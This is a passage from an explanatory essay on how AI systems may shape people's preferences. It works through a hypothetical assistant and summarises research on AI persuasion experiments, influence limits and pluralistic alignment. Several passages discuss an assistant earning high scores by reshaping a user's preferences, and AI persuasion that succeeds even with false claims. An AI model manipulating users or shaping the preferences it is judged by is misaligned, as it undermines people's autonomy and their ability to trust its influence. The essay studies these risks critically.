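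An assistant judged by the preferences Ruth had at the start would have a reason to keep her as her parents had left her, even if she began to have doubts. If it were judged by the preferences she ends up with, it could earn a high score by shaping them. A third option is to use the preferences she would have developed without the assistant. This leaves her to the influence of her family and neighbours, and it rules out the assistant helping her think more clearly than they do.

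Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing only policies that every possible version of the person would think at least as good as leaving her alone. This is the most cautious option, but in Bob's case the only policy it allows is doing nothing. If Ruth the housewife and Ruth the bookkeeper would disagree about whether the assistant should mention the job, the assistant could never mention it. They compare eight such standards and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

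Carroll and colleagues also note that the numbers in Bob's example could describe a case where the influence seems welcome. A girl might hate her first piano lesson and love all the later ones, and few people would accuse her teacher of manipulation. Her scores could match Bob's, so to distinguish the two cases we need to know how each person changed and whether what they came to believe was true. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic anyway, because people often manage to help friends whose preferences are changing without a theory of how to do it.

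### How persuasive AI systems are

Bob is imaginary, but there is now good evidence that AI systems can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. They weren't told whether they were chatting with an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Conversations intended to persuade typically lasted about 14 minutes.

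The AI systems did better than every group of human persuaders, even though the best human performers could win up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and received about eight hours' pay to research them.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
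| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

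The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers made it write at roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when claims were false.

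The debunking version of the argument applies here, because if false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, being persuaded this way is little evidence that a belief is true. The independence version applies too, because one company's model can talk to millions of voters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could influence public debates by choosing which positions their models argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

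However, most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 rated the policies a second time. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations either.

The experiments also differ from Ruth's situation. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, the participants were paid volunteers, and the main subject was public policy. A belief about wives that Ruth learned throughout her childhood may be much harder to change than an opinion about a policy. But she may talk to her assistant every day for ten years, and researchers do not yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

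### Limiting influence and keeping up with change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think AI systems will inevitably help form people's preferences, so they propose limits on how they do so. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants and practical goals to a person's identity and values. An AI would try to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that kept these layers reasonably consistent and that the person would endorse afterwards. They also want the person's beliefs to stay grounded in evidence, with protection against manipulation.

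They express the consistency requirement as a limit on total inner conflict. If *D*ₜ measures how much a person's layers of preference disagree at time *t*, the sum of γᵗ × *D*ₜ over the whole period must not exceed a tolerance ε. Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later conflict less weight.

At present, Ruth's wants, goals and identity all agree, so her conflict is 0. Suppose hearing about the bookkeeping job again would leave her torn for three months, with a conflict of 2 each month, until she decided. With γ = 1, the total is 6, so the assistant could mention the job if the tolerance were 7 but not if it were 5. A strict limit would therefore protect a contented person's upbringing from almost any challenge, and somebody at the company or a regulator would have to choose the limit.

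The requirement of later endorsement has a different weakness, because Kanwal and Tran would judge the assistant's influence by the preferences Ruth has at the end. An assistant that had thoroughly changed her mind would probably earn her approval. The limit on manipulation has to prevent this, so it is the most important part of the proposal. They present their mathematics as a starting point that others will need to complete.

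Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, discusses changes in a whole society. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, note a long-standing worry that technology can lock in particular values and relationships of authority. Freedman illustrates this worry by imagining that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field of AI had succeeded at once and given their system the values of the time, and that everyone had used it ever since. The system would presumably have told Ruth's grandmother to stay at home and would now be telling Ruth the same.

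Freedman's remedy is a jury of small reward models, each imitating one person's preferences. The system first learns a few patterns that explain how people's choices differ, and describes each person as a mixture of those patterns. When a user asks a question, the AI drafts several answers, the jury ranks them, and an instant run-off vote selects one. This voting rule prevents near-copies of an answer from changing the result. Every so often, new people answer a few of the original questions. The system works out their mixtures and adds them to the pool of jurors, which takes far fewer resources than training everything again.

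Freedman tested the method on simulated people from different centuries. Three quarters of the sixteenth-century group were "traditionalists" who gave great weight to authority and purity, while 70 per cent of the twenty-first-century group were "progressives" who gave both a negative weight. Juries drawn from the two groups would probably choose very different plans for Ruth.

The method tracks changes in opinion, whether or not they are improvements. If most people came to believe again that wives shouldn't have jobs, new juries would gradually reflect that belief. It also can't distinguish people who have reconsidered their views from people whom an AI has persuaded, so a model could still help create the majority it serves. Freedman's jury could include people who rarely use an assistant, so that researchers could compare them with the other jurors. But people who avoid assistants probably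 differ from everyone else in other ways, including how their parents raised them.
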